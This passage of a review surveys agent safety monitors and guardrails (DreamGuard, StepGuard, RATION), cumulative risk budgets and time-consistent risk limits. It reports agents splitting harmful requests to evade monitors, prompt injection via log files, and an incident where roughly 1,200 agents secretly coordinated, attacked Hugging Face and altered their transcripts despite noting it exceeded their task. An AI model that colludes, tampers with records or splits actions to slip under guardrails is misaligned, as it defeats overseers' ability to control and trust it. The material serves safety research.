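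The question a monitor is asked to judge matters as much as the text it reads. The monitor that judges the combined intent of the tasks has the highest AUC on split requests, but it does little better than chance on injected instructions. The transcript contains the same malicious text whether the agent obeys the instruction or refuses it, so a monitor has to consider how the agent responded to tell the two cases apart.

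All the monitors are poor at locating the harm in split requests. Even the best one raises its first alarm inside the window for only half of the harmful transcripts. That figure is optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold on the same transcripts they used for evaluation. When they set it on separate benign transcripts, the share fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

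Nearly all of the badly timed alarms were early. An early alarm still prevents the harm, but these alarms often came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and monitors that stop agents there may also stop people with innocent purposes. Pramod and colleagues tested this with copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. On most of the underlying models, the monitors that judge actions still raised the alarm on 28% to 48% of these copies. They seem to respond partly to what the user asks for, even if the agent never does it.

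Some of the timing errors may come from the way the study defines the window. The user's request often comes one message before the agent commits to it, and an alarm at the request counts as early. When Pramod and colleagues allowed alarms up to four messages before the window, the scores of five monitors rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. For split requests, language models chose where each window started. In a check on 40 transcripts, two models chose the same message only 67.5% of the time.

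### Guards that use the history at each step

DreamGuard, the fast guardrail by Lin and colleagues, predicts how each proposed action would change its fixed-size summary of the trajectory. It uses the prediction to compute one score for immediate hazard and another for signs that the trajectory is heading towards a hazard. Because these early signs are weak, DreamGuard averages the second score over recent steps before combining it with the first. It blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score is high and puts it on hold if the combined score is high.

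*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to read the user's request, the available tools, the full history rather than a summary, and the proposed action. The model classifies the action as safe or unsafe and names the type of risk. The training data include groups of trajectories that share a history and diverge at one risky step, where the agent takes the risky action, declines it, or continues in a safer way. A model trained on these groups can't succeed by treating the history alone as a sign of danger.

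On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened early in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. PolicyGuard, which mainly judges the current action, caught 22.2% of the unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 66.7% of the safe ones. The difference is large, but the test seems to have been small. All the detection and false-alarm rates that Lin and colleagues report for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, which suggests about 27 trajectories of each kind. DreamGuard's false-alarm rate would then represent a single trajectory. Lin and colleagues also trained DreamGuard on other trajectories from SafetyDrift. On three benchmarks that they had not trained it on, it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones.

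Zheng and colleagues tested StepGuard on working agents while simulated attackers tried to misdirect them. It reduced the attacks' average success rate by 77.3%, so about 23 of every 100 otherwise successful attacks still worked. The agents' average score on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points. In separate tests on recorded actions, StepGuard was 95.7% accurate on one benchmark and 73.8% on another. These figures can't show whether StepGuard or DreamGuard is better, because the two groups used different agents, measures and training data.

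Lin and colleagues removed the part of DreamGuard that carries information from step to step, and tested the guardrail on a benchmark of mostly immediate hazards. Without this memory, DreamGuard caught every unsafe trajectory, compared with 77.2% before, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 73.7%. The history can therefore help show that an action is safe as well as that it is harmful. Deleting a folder, for example, looks dangerous without the record that the user asked for it ten steps earlier.

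A fixed-size summary could still lose a detail that matters much later. The pharmacy guardrail's summary would have to keep a record of medicine A through hundreds of unrelated prescriptions. Re-reading the full history avoids that loss as long as the history fits in the model's input.

### Plans that span sessions, users or agents

The history a guardrail reads must begin and end somewhere. A patient who collects medicine A at one pharmacy and medicine B at another has a clean record at each. Similarly, a monitor that reads one session cannot connect it with the next unless someone passes on the earlier record.

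The transcripts in the Oxford benchmark each involve one user and one main agent, so they do not test plans spread over several users. But Pramod and colleagues do cite a study by Josh Hills and colleagues (2026) of an agent that pursued a hidden side task across several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The agent evaded monitors that merely received more of the history, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicious signs built up caught it. Access to the whole record may therefore not be enough if the monitor judges afresh each time.

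A joint plan can extend far beyond one agent, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents instead found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

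One agent's record would often have contained only a fragment of this work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Read alone, such an agent's record might look like a failed attempt at an ordinary test. It made most sense to judge the group as a whole, but a monitor would first have had to discover that the group existed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of those that cooperated had different tasks.

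The incident is weaker evidence against judging single actions than it may seem. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. OpenAI's "auto-review" system, which checks individual requests for elevated permissions, was not running during the evaluations. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later ran it on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

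The monitors that read a model's written reasoning were not either, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour knowing what had happened. The claim is still plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. It suggests that a monitor may catch a joint plan from one participant's record, without reconstructing the whole plan.

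An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents that were already using a shared service to exchange messages in an earlier run of the same evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

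Trajectory monitors also depend on an accurate record. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly in small tests of whether they could. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because METR believed that its transcripts were the ones a grader would have used. If METR is right, reading the whole trajectory would not have been enough, because parts of the record would have been false.

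A later review has the same problem on a larger scale. METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data.

### What a suspicion score leaves out

A trajectory monitor does not usually produce a harm probability that designers could compare with C. The language models in the Oxford benchmark give a score from 1 to 10, but these scores have no established conversion to probabilities, so a 7 cannot be read as a 70% chance of harm. StepGuard gives a verdict without a probability.

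DreamGuard's scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are not calibrated probabilities of harm either. A calibrated score of 0.2 would mean that harm follows in about 20% of such cases. For DreamGuard's second score, the training target for a step shortly before a hazard depends on the distance to the hazard:

$$\text{target} = e^{-(d-1)/\rho}$$

Here d is the number of steps until the hazard and ρ sets how fast the target falls. If ρ is 2, a step three steps before a hazard has a target of 0.37, although the hazard followed in every training example with that target. DreamGuard then combines its scores with a formula for the chance that at least one of several independent causes produces an effect. Two of the formula's three inputs are averages of the same score, so they are far from independent. With all weights set to 1, three inputs of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.66.

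Lin and colleagues calibrate the threshold for putting an action on hold so that only a chosen share of safe trajectories would trigger a false alarm. This controls how often the guardrail interrupts safe work, provided that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, but it does not limit the probability of harm in the trajectories that the guardrail allows.

The probability that a trajectory is harmful after an alarm also depends on how common misuse is. A monitor might catch 94% of harmful trajectories and raise false alarms on 10% of benign ones. If half of all trajectories are harmful, as in the main set of split requests, a trajectory that triggers an alarm has a 90% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is only 0.9%, and a guardrail with C at 0.01 would allow the trajectory despite the alarm. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world, so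 the second case is closer to ordinary use.

A trajectory can also be dangerous without looking suspicious. Each harmful transcript in the Oxford benchmark carries out a harmful intention, so a monitor can look for signs of one. The 100 routine actions that each had a 0.9% chance of causing harm involved no bad intention. A monitor that rates suspicion could reasonably give every one of them the lowest score, even though together they were more likely than not to cause harm.

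In principle, developers could calibrate a trajectory score by recording how often each score precedes harm. For severe harms, this would take a lot of data. If 1 trajectory in 10,000 ends in harm, they would need about 100,000 to observe ten cases. The steps within a trajectory also depend on one another, and agents and their tasks change over time. Bensalem and colleagues want each of their safety layers to carry a probabilistic guarantee, but they list two open problems: how to estimate such guarantees from dependent records, and how to maintain them as conditions change.

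A single score also doesn't provide the set of theories that the worst-case rule requires. The Oxford researchers average five scores from most of their monitors, but any spread among the five reflects randomness in one model's answers, not how much the estimated danger varies across credible theories of the world. And unlike probabilities, suspicion scores can't be added to get an upper limit on total risk.

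## The case for a cumulative risk budget

A cumulative risk budget limits the sum of the harm probabilities that a guardrail permits over a whole task or deployment. The designer sets this limit, B. Before each action, the guardrail estimates an upper bound on the harm probability that the action adds. If it allows the action, it subtracts that estimate from the budget. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, it blocks the action, substitutes a safer one, or refers the decision to a person.

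A per-action threshold of 0.01 let through all 100 actions, each with a 0.009 probability of harm. With a cumulative budget of 0.10, the guardrail allows eleven of them and blocks the twelfth, because only 0.001 of the budget is left. If the risks are independent, the probability that any of the eleven causes harm is about 0.095.

### Why total harm stays within B

Let $p_t$ be the true probability that the action at step t causes the first harm, given everything that happened before it, and let $c_t$ be its charge. The charges are valid if $c_t$ is at least $p_t$ for every action the guardrail allows. Suppose also that stopping does no harm. Then

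$$P(\text{harm}) = E\Big[\sum_t p_t\Big] \le E\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le B$$

The first harm can occur at only one step, so the probability of any harm is the sum of the probabilities that the first harm occurs at each step. The first inequality holds because the charges are valid, and the second because the guardrail never deducts more than B in any history. This is Boole's inequality (the union bound), adapted to an agent that chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

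The charges could come from the 2024 credible set, whose highest harm estimate is valid at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. A budget of B then limits total harm to δ + B, whereas a threshold of C on each of T actions limits it to δ + T × C, so the budget's limit doesn't grow with the length of the task. A running budget also needs no forecast of the agent's later behaviour, unlike a limit on harm in the rest of the plan, and a new plan starts with whatever budget the old one left.

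Valid charges can still be much too high. If the 100 actions all depend on one untested backup and the harm would appear only much later, the guardrail stops after eleven actions, although the total risk is only 0.009. It can charge 0.009 once and nothing afterwards only if it can detect that the actions all share a single risk.

### Equal and unequal shares

A designer could also divide the total among the steps in advance. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) does this in a framework that tracks the risk from three components of an AI system: its data, hardware and models. Each component has its own risk limit, and δ is the permitted chance that any of them exceeds its limit at any of T steps. The paper's theorem holds for any division of δ into shares that add up to no more than δ. A corollary gives every component an equal share of δ/(3T) at every step. With δ at 0.05 and 100 steps, each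 share is 1 in 6,000.

Banerjee and Raju note that equal shares are easy to implement but need not be efficient. Suppose a task has 99 routine actions with a risk of 0.0001 each and one database change with a risk of 0.05. The total is about 0.06, within a budget of 0.10. Equal shares would give each action 0.001, so the guardrail would block the database change and leave more than 0.09 of the budget unused. A running budget allows all 100 actions, but it serves them in the order they arrive, so a designer who knows that an important risky step is coming may want to reserve some of the budget for it.

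Their theorem also has a term for calibration error, the amount by which an estimate may be too low. The estimate plus this error must fit within the share. An error of 0.0001, over 100 steps and three components, uses up 0.03 of the 0.05. If the error exceeds 1 in 6,000, even an estimate of zero fails. A running budget has the same problem because each charge needs a margin for error, and over a long task the margins alone could exhaust the budget.

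### Charging for the difference an action makes

Chen's (2026) working paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats the charge as an insurance premium. The "toll" on an action is the risk of taking it minus the risk of taking a safe default instead. The safe default for sending an email might be to save a draft, and for deleting a database table, to log the proposed deletion. A contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the operator can't pick whichever one makes the toll smallest. If an action is less risky than its default, the toll is zero, and nothing is added to the budget.

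The guardrail carries out an action only if an upper estimate of its toll fits in the remaining budget, and it then deducts that estimate. Chen assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates are at least as high as the true tolls for all the actions the guardrail evaluates. So, with at least the same probability, the true tolls of the actions it carries out add up to no more than the initial budget, because each true toll is at most the amount deducted for it and the total deducted never exceeds the budget.

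The hard part is satisfying the assumption. Chen suggests conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a safety margin. Its simplest form requires new cases to resemble past ones, which can fail when an agent chooses its actions in response to the guardrail's estimates. Chen points to variants that adapt during use but does not prove a general result for an adversary. Estimates from the 2024 credible set avoid this problem if the prior includes the true theory.

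Chen measures risk in terms of losses and describes the result as "a reserve accounting guarantee, not a welfare theorem". The result doesn't show that tolls improve outcomes overall. The agent may have no safer substitute for an action with a high toll and refuse to work, or its rewards may push it towards worse outcomes elsewhere.

A stronger conclusion is available if the loss is just the binary variable H and each toll assumes that the agent will take only safe defaults afterwards. Let $V_t$ be the probability of harm if the agent takes only safe defaults from step t onwards. The toll on an action is then the expected rise in this probability. Over the whole task the rises add up to the difference between the final probability and the initial one, so with valid charges

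$$P(\text{harm}) = V_0 + E[\text{sum of tolls}] \le V_0 + B$$

Here $V_0$ is the risk if the agent takes only safe defaults. If the estimates can fail with probability δ, the limit is $V_0 + B + \delta$.

This toll avoids two of the problems with the limits on single actions. The weather report counts as zero, as it did under the log-odds limit. When either of two predictions is enough to cause harm, releasing the first raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.9, so its toll is 0.899, more than any sensible budget would allow. If the toll were calculated on the assumption that the agent would release the second prediction anyway, the toll for the first would be zero. Chen requires the assumption about later behaviour to be fixed but leaves its content to the contract, so the protection against redundant causes depends on which assumption the contract specifies.

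### Why dividing an action changes nothing

Chen also proves a result about splitting. Let E be the agent's cumulative exposure, such as the number of records it has exported, and let Φ(E) be the total charge for that exposure, with Φ(0) = 0. Each new action costs the difference it makes to Φ:

$$\text{charge} = \Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E)$$

When these differences are added up, every intermediate value of Φ is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the last value minus the first. The total therefore depends on how much exposure the agent accumulated, not on how many actions it used.

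As an example, suppose the chance of harm from exporting customer records is 0.04 × (E/1,000)², because a larger set is easier to misuse.

| How the agent exports 1,000 records | Charges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One export | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ten exports of 100, charged by cumulative exposure | From 0.0004 up to 0.0076 | 0.04 |
| Ten exports of 100, each charged as though it were the first | 0.0004 each | 0.004 |
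| Two exports of 500 under separate budgets | 0.01 each | 0.02 |

Without memory, splitting the export reduces the total charge to a tenth, as the third row shows. The same formula also prevents the opposite error, overcharging. For the actions that all depend on one backup, Φ would rise to 0.009 with the first action and stay there.

The theorem assumes that the guardrail observes the cumulative exposure, attributes it to the right account, and updates it before the next action. It also assumes that the exposure captures everything about the agent's past actions in that account that affects the risk. Counting prescriptions, for example, would not be enough for the pharmacy, because only the combination of medicines A and B is dangerous. Exposure can be a list of quantities, so the guardrail could count each medicine separately. But totals cannot capture the order of actions, and Chen acknowledges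 that if order affects the risk, an agent could lower its charges by choosing the order.

### Where one account ends and another begins

The fourth row of the table shows the main limitation. Chen's theorem applies only within one "underwriting boundary", the unit for which the guardrail keeps a running total. A boundary might combine a legal entity, a rolling time period, a category of action and a currency, and the total starts again outside it.

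A corollary therefore shows that resistance to splitting depends on where the designer draws the boundaries. Chen lists possible measures, including combining all accounts under common control, linking related companies and similar categories of action, and auditing for relabelled actions. The contract must also ensure that opening a new session or working through another agent doesn't reset the information used to set charges. Chen writes that this condition "fails by default for naive boundary designs". The theorem is correct but elementary, and most of the protection has to come from these boundary rules.

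The period a budget covers matters too. If an agent receives a new budget of 0.10 every month, the limits add up to 1.2 over a year, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. If the agent uses the full budget each month and the months are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is about 0.72.

A companion paper by Chen (2026), *Insuring Every Action*, tests charges of this kind in four settings that cover database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority to act ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a budget that suits one setting may be useless in another. In a live test, three language models proposed changes to a real database, and none caused a loss when the budget was low. This is not surprising, because a low budget blocks many of the proposals that carry a charge.

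The companion paper sorts actions into seven classes and exempts three of them from the budget, including payments below a fixed cap. The cap doesn't rise with the budget, so a larger budget doesn't allow an agent's large refunds to count as small. But unless another rule limits their total, an agent could issue a long series of refunds below the cap without reducing its budget, even though the budget is meant to limit small actions that add up.

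### Counts as a substitute for probabilities

Valid harm probabilities are hard to obtain, so a practical system may count something easier to observe. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect agents from prompt injection attacks. In the paper's example, an instruction in a log file makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

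RATION has two kinds of cumulative limit. The first comes from the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, and RATION blocks any action that would exceed it. The second limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. RATION sets these limits from records of similar harmless tasks, by default at a level that 95% of those tasks stayed within. When the agent reaches one of these limits, RATION holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises the limit by half. The second kind of limit therefore acts as a repeated warning and does not cap the total. For example, a limit of 20 calls would rise to about 101 after four interventions.

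Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. On the hardest, DTap, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, while the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 65.7% to 69.1%. On the others, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. RATION also includes ordinary checks on single actions, so these results don't show how much the cumulative limits contributed. For that, Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time, on the telecom part of DTap and on a second benchmark, AgentDyn:

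| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecom | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's rules for single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus the user's cumulative limits | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus limits based on similar tasks | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Rules for single actions account for most of the improvement. The cumulative limits helped substantially on AgentDyn, where tasks are more open-ended, and much less on DTap. The last step on AgentDyn also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. When attackers repeatedly adjusted their instructions to defeat RATION in the telecom tests, 12% to 15.7% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks mostly altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the trusted descriptions reduced the success rate to 1.2%.

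In another test, which had no attacker, agents ran into ordinary errors, such as a missing web page, and some responded by searching places the user hadn't authorised. RATION reduced the share of unsafe executions with a missing page from 83.3% without a defence to zero. The percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, so the test may have included as few as 12 executions for each defence.

The evaluation supports the claim that cumulative counts catch some attacks that other checks miss. RATION does not put an upper limit on the probability of harm, because it never estimates that probability. The number of calls doesn't measure it either, since a single call may do far more harm than a hundred others.

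Before adopting a budget, a developer might replay old records to see where the budget would have stopped the agent. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *AGENT-RISK* that these records must include when the harm occurred, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether the stop would have come in time. In their experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit they could certify on a stopping rule's harm rate by as much as 2.5 times. Developers can learn even less from replay about a system like RATION, which lets the agent try something else after an intervention, because the old records contain no such attempts. Zhao and colleagues could not decide from a log of 7,200 tasks whether to adopt either of two rules of this kind.

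### The sum of the worst cases

A cumulative risk budget becomes more restrictive when it is unclear which theory is true. Suppose a plan has two steps and there are two credible theories. Under one theory, the first step has a risk of 0.02 and the second has none, while the other theory reverses these risks.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
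| Second theory | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest risk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The plan has a risk of 0.02 whichever theory is true. But a guardrail that assesses each step under the theory that makes that step riskiest deducts 0.02 twice, for a total of 0.04. With a budget of 0.03, it would allow the first step and block the second.

This error can only go in one direction. Let $r_t(i)$ be the risk of step t under theory i. For any single theory, the risk of each step is at most the highest risk that any theory gives that step. Adding over the steps preserves this relationship, and since it holds for every theory, it holds for the worst one:

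$$\max_i \sum_t r_t(i) \;\le\; \sum_t \max_i r_t(i)$$

Counting each step at its worst-case risk is therefore safe but may use up more of the budget than necessary. The total equals the plan's worst-case risk if one theory is the worst at every step. But if each of 50 theories assigns a risk of 0.02 to a different one of 50 steps and no risk to the others, the total is 1.00, although the plan's risk is only 0.02 under any of the theories. Chen's working paper sets the premium for each irreversible action using the worst model for that action, so a series of these premiums could add up to too much in the same way.

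The two sides are also equal if the set of theories is rectangular, apart from a small correction because the first harm can happen only once. The smallest rectangular set for the example adds a theory that assigns a risk of 0.02 to each step, and this theory accounts for the full charge. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) shows that enlarging a set in this way gives the tightest upper bound from a standard class of time-consistent measures. A designer who wants consistent worst-case charges that are never too low therefore can't expect lower charges from another measure in that class.

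The guardrail could avoid the waste by keeping a separate running total for each theory and blocking an action only if it would take some credible theory's total above B. In the example, both totals end at 0.02, so the plan fits a budget of 0.03. The probability of harm is still at most δ + B, because the true theory's total can't exceed B as long as that theory stays in the credible set.

But the guardrail must now keep a total for every theory, including those outside the credible set, because they may re-enter it later. There may be infinitely many theories. The guardrail can also reverse its plans again. In the storage tank example, before the gauge test, testing and then venting has a risk of 1/3 under every theory. After the test, venting adds a risk of 1 to the total for the theory with no blocked pipe, so the guardrail would block a plan that was within a budget of 0.4 before the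 test.

### Reversals with only one theory

A guardrail that limits the risk of a whole plan can reverse its decision even without ambiguity. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of meeting a situation where its next step carries a 10% risk of harm. Both figures are known, and the rest of the plan is safe. At the start, the plan's risk is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.01. If the situation arises and the guardrail recalculates the risk at that point, the result is 0.10, ten times the limit. The faulty database copy caused the same kind of reversal.

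Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the reversal can also run in the opposite direction. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through his example. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. It has an even chance of entering either of two situations. In the first, it has no choice and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In the second, it can choose action a, which earns 10 dollars per step, or action b, which earns 20 dollars per step but means spending 10% of its time in bad states.

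Judged from the start, choosing b gives an average of 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 15%, which breaks the limit, so the plan must choose a. But if the system applies the same limit afresh when it reaches the second situation, the 10% from b is acceptable, and the system switches to b because b earns more. A system that always does this will spend 15% of its time in bad states on average, which is over the limit, even though every fresh check passed. Haviv's example is the reverse of the case of the 10% step, where judging afresh blocks an acceptable plan.

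Risk researchers in finance and control engineering have studied such reversals at length. Some come from the way a measure summarises risk. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe a limit on the variance of total costs. An agent pays either 0 or 10 at the first stage, with equal probability, and normally pays 10 at the second. If the limit rules out this variance, the agent has to seek out an extra loss whenever it paid nothing at the first stage, paying 20 at the second so that the total is always 20.

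Another common measure of risk is the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. Suppose the average over the worst two thirds must not exceed zero, and a plan leads to one of two situations. In the first, the loss is 20, −20 or −20. In the second, it is 10, −10 or −10. All six outcomes are equally likely. The measure is zero in each situation, so either would be acceptable once the agent reached it. But the worst four outcomes of the whole plan are 20, 10, −10 and −10, which average 2.5, so the plan fails.

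*A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) covers ways to avoid these inconsistencies. One builds the measure recursively, from the last stage back to the first. Another uses "m-stable" sets of probabilities, the financial counterpart of rectangular sets. The survey also lists as time-consistent the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to large losses. Chen uses that measure for the reference version of the tolls.

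But even with a consistent measure, a plan that meets a limit today can break the same limit tomorrow, as Chow and Pavone point out. The probability of harm under one theory is an ordinary expectation, which is consistent, and it still produced the reversal with the 10% step. This happens because the limit stays the same while the situation changes.

### Carrying the limit forward

The obvious remedy is to change the limit along with the situation. Chong and colleagues prove that the original plan remains best at each later stage if the limit there takes account of the other branches:

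$$\text{limit in a branch} = \frac{\text{original limit} - \text{risk from the other branches}}{\text{probability of the branch}}$$

The budget weights the risk from every other branch by that branch's probability. In Haviv's example, the limit in the second situation becomes (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.20)/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out b. For the agent facing the 10% step, the limit becomes 0.01/0.05 = 0.20, which allows the step.

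Chow and Pavone build this into planning by treating the remaining permitted risk as part of the agent's situation. At each stage, the plan assigns a new limit to every situation that might follow, and the probability-weighted average of these limits must not exceed the current limit. The agent could assign 0.10 to the 5% branch and about 0.005 to everything else. This budget can grow or shrink, while the running budget that subtracts each action's risk can only shrink.

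With B at 0.01, the running budget would block the 10% step, because the full charge of 0.10 applies once the agent is in the branch. Its limit holds along every possible history, while a plan-level limit holds only on average across histories. Haviv reports that limits on each individual history avoid the inconsistency. A guardrail that checked every branch of a plan against such a budget would reject this plan at the outset and would not have to reverse its decision later. But it would reject the plan even though the total risk, 0.005, is half the budget.

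Carrying the limit forward has a serious drawback in unlikely branches. If the dangerous situation had a probability of 0.01, the limit there would be 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the guardrail would allow an action that was certain to cause harm. Chong and colleagues accept that limits can become unreasonably loose in this way. The guardrail would allow the action because of safe branches that the agent might have entered but didn't. The same objection applied to venting the tank because of a gauge fault that the test had already ruled out.

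Chong and colleagues also conclude that a limit should cover only what the decision-maker controls. In Haviv's example, the system has no choice in the first situation, yet the 20% risk there uses up most of the limit for the second. Counting only the risk an action adds to a safe default would leave out that 20%. It would not settle the case of the 10% step, because the agent's own action creates that risk. A designer could combine the carried limit with a fixed ceiling on any single action, such as 0.15. The guardrail would then allow the 10% step and refuse certain harm, but the ceiling could still stop an approved plan in any branch where every remaining option had a risk above 0.15.

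## Whether an adversary can exploit these rules

An agent that knows its guardrail's rule can look for actions that the rule misjudges, and so can an outsider who influences what the agent does or sees. Economists and philosophers test rules for such weaknesses by asking whether a trader who knows an agent's rule could offer it several bets that it would accept one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The trader does not need to know more about the world than the agent does.

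According to a classic argument, an agent is safe from Dutch books only if its odds behave like ordinary probabilities. Halpern points out that this argument assumes the agent will take either side of a bet at the same odds. Stock market dealers buy at one price and sell at a higher one, and an agent with a set of theories can do the same. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black. A worst-case agent would pay nothing for this ticket and would sell one only for 2/3 or more. An agent with separate buying and selling prices can avoid a Dutch book without settling on a single probability.

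### Bets offered together

Let $E_i[X]$ be the average payoff of bet X under theory i, and let V(X) be the lowest such average over the set of theories. For two bets X and Y, let k be the theory that is least favourable to the pair. Then

$$V(X + Y) = E_k[X] + E_k[Y] \;\ge\; V(X) + V(Y)$$

because theory k cannot value either bet below that bet's own minimum. Adding further bets one at a time extends the result to any number. The same reasoning showed that a risk budget charged at each step's worst case can overstate a plan's risk but never understate it.

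Suppose an agent follows a strict worst-case rule and accepts a bet only if its worst-case value is at least zero. By the inequality, the bets it accepts also have a combined worst-case value of at least zero. A bundle that lost money in every state would have a negative value under every theory, so the agent never accepts, one by one, bets that together guarantee a loss. The proof assumes that the agent judges every bet by the same set of theories, which is true if the bets all arrive together.

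Even a small tolerance for loss removes this protection. If the agent accepts any bet whose worst-case value is at least −ε, it can be certain to lose as much as nε over n bets. With ε at 0.01, a trader could charge the agent 0.01 a hundred times and give nothing in return. A guardrail's threshold C is the same kind of tolerance, so small permitted risks accumulate. An agent that assigns one probability to each event would lose just as much with the same tolerance, so ambiguity aversion does not cause the loss.

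A designer who finds it too strict to judge a bet only by its worst case might instead score it by the average of its worst and best cases. Suppose there are three possible states, and the agent knows nothing about their probabilities. A bet pays 1 in the first state and loses 0.9 in the other two, so it scores 0.05 and the agent accepts it. The agent also accepts the matching bets on the second and third states. Whichever state occurs, one bet pays 1 and the other two lose 0.9 each, so the agent loses 0.8 in total. If offered the three bets as a single bundle, the agent would have refused, because the bundle scores −0.8.

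In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) discusses a similar "midpoint rule", under which an agent bets as if each event's probability were in the middle of its range. He wrote that this agent bets as if it had precise probabilities, but he later withdrew the claim. It fails for the three bets because the middle of each range is 1/2, and three states that exclude one another cannot each have a probability of 1/2.

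The half-weight rule could also deduct too little from a risk budget. Suppose one of three servers holds the only copy of a file, and deleting that server has a 0.06 chance of causing harm. Each of three theories rules out a different server and considers the other two equally likely to hold the file. An agent asks to delete all three servers at once.

| Rule for setting the charge | Charge per deletion | Total for all three |
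|---|---|---|
| Half weight to the best case | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| Average over equally likely theories | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Worst case | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Deleting all three has a risk of 0.06 under every theory. With a budget of 0.05, the half-weight rule allows all three deletions, the average allows two and the worst case allows one. Only under the half-weight rule do the separate risk estimates add up to less than the true total, so an agent could exceed the budget by asking for the deletions separately.

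### Two good bets refused

Elga's main argument concerns the opposite failure, in which an agent turns down a guaranteed gain. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence seems too thin to give an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and many philosophers would give a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would always have an exact probability.

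Suppose an agent gives this range for rain tomorrow and cares only about money. A trader offers it bet A, then immediately offers it bet B.

| | Rain | No rain | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −7.5 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with a single probability accepts A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so it always accepts at least one. An agent that applies the worst-case rule to each bet refuses both and gives up a guaranteed gain of 5. This is consistent with the bundle inequality, which requires only that the pair be worth at least as much as its parts.

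The agent knows about both bets in advance, and its opinion about the rain doesn't change between them, so neither surprise nor new evidence can excuse refusing both. Elga finds it obvious that refusing both is irrational, and says he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees. But the philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that a rational agent might refuse both bets, and Elga quotes Teddy Seidenfeld's remark on a similar case that "cowards may be rational".

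Elga considers several ways to make the agent take B after refusing A. One is to narrow its range to 60–80% as soon as it refuses A, so that B looks attractive. But then people would have to become more confident of rain after choosing to wear a rain poncho and less confident after choosing a suede jacket, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Hanany and Klibanoff's plan-dependent updating faces much the same objection, since it also discards theories because of what the agent decided.

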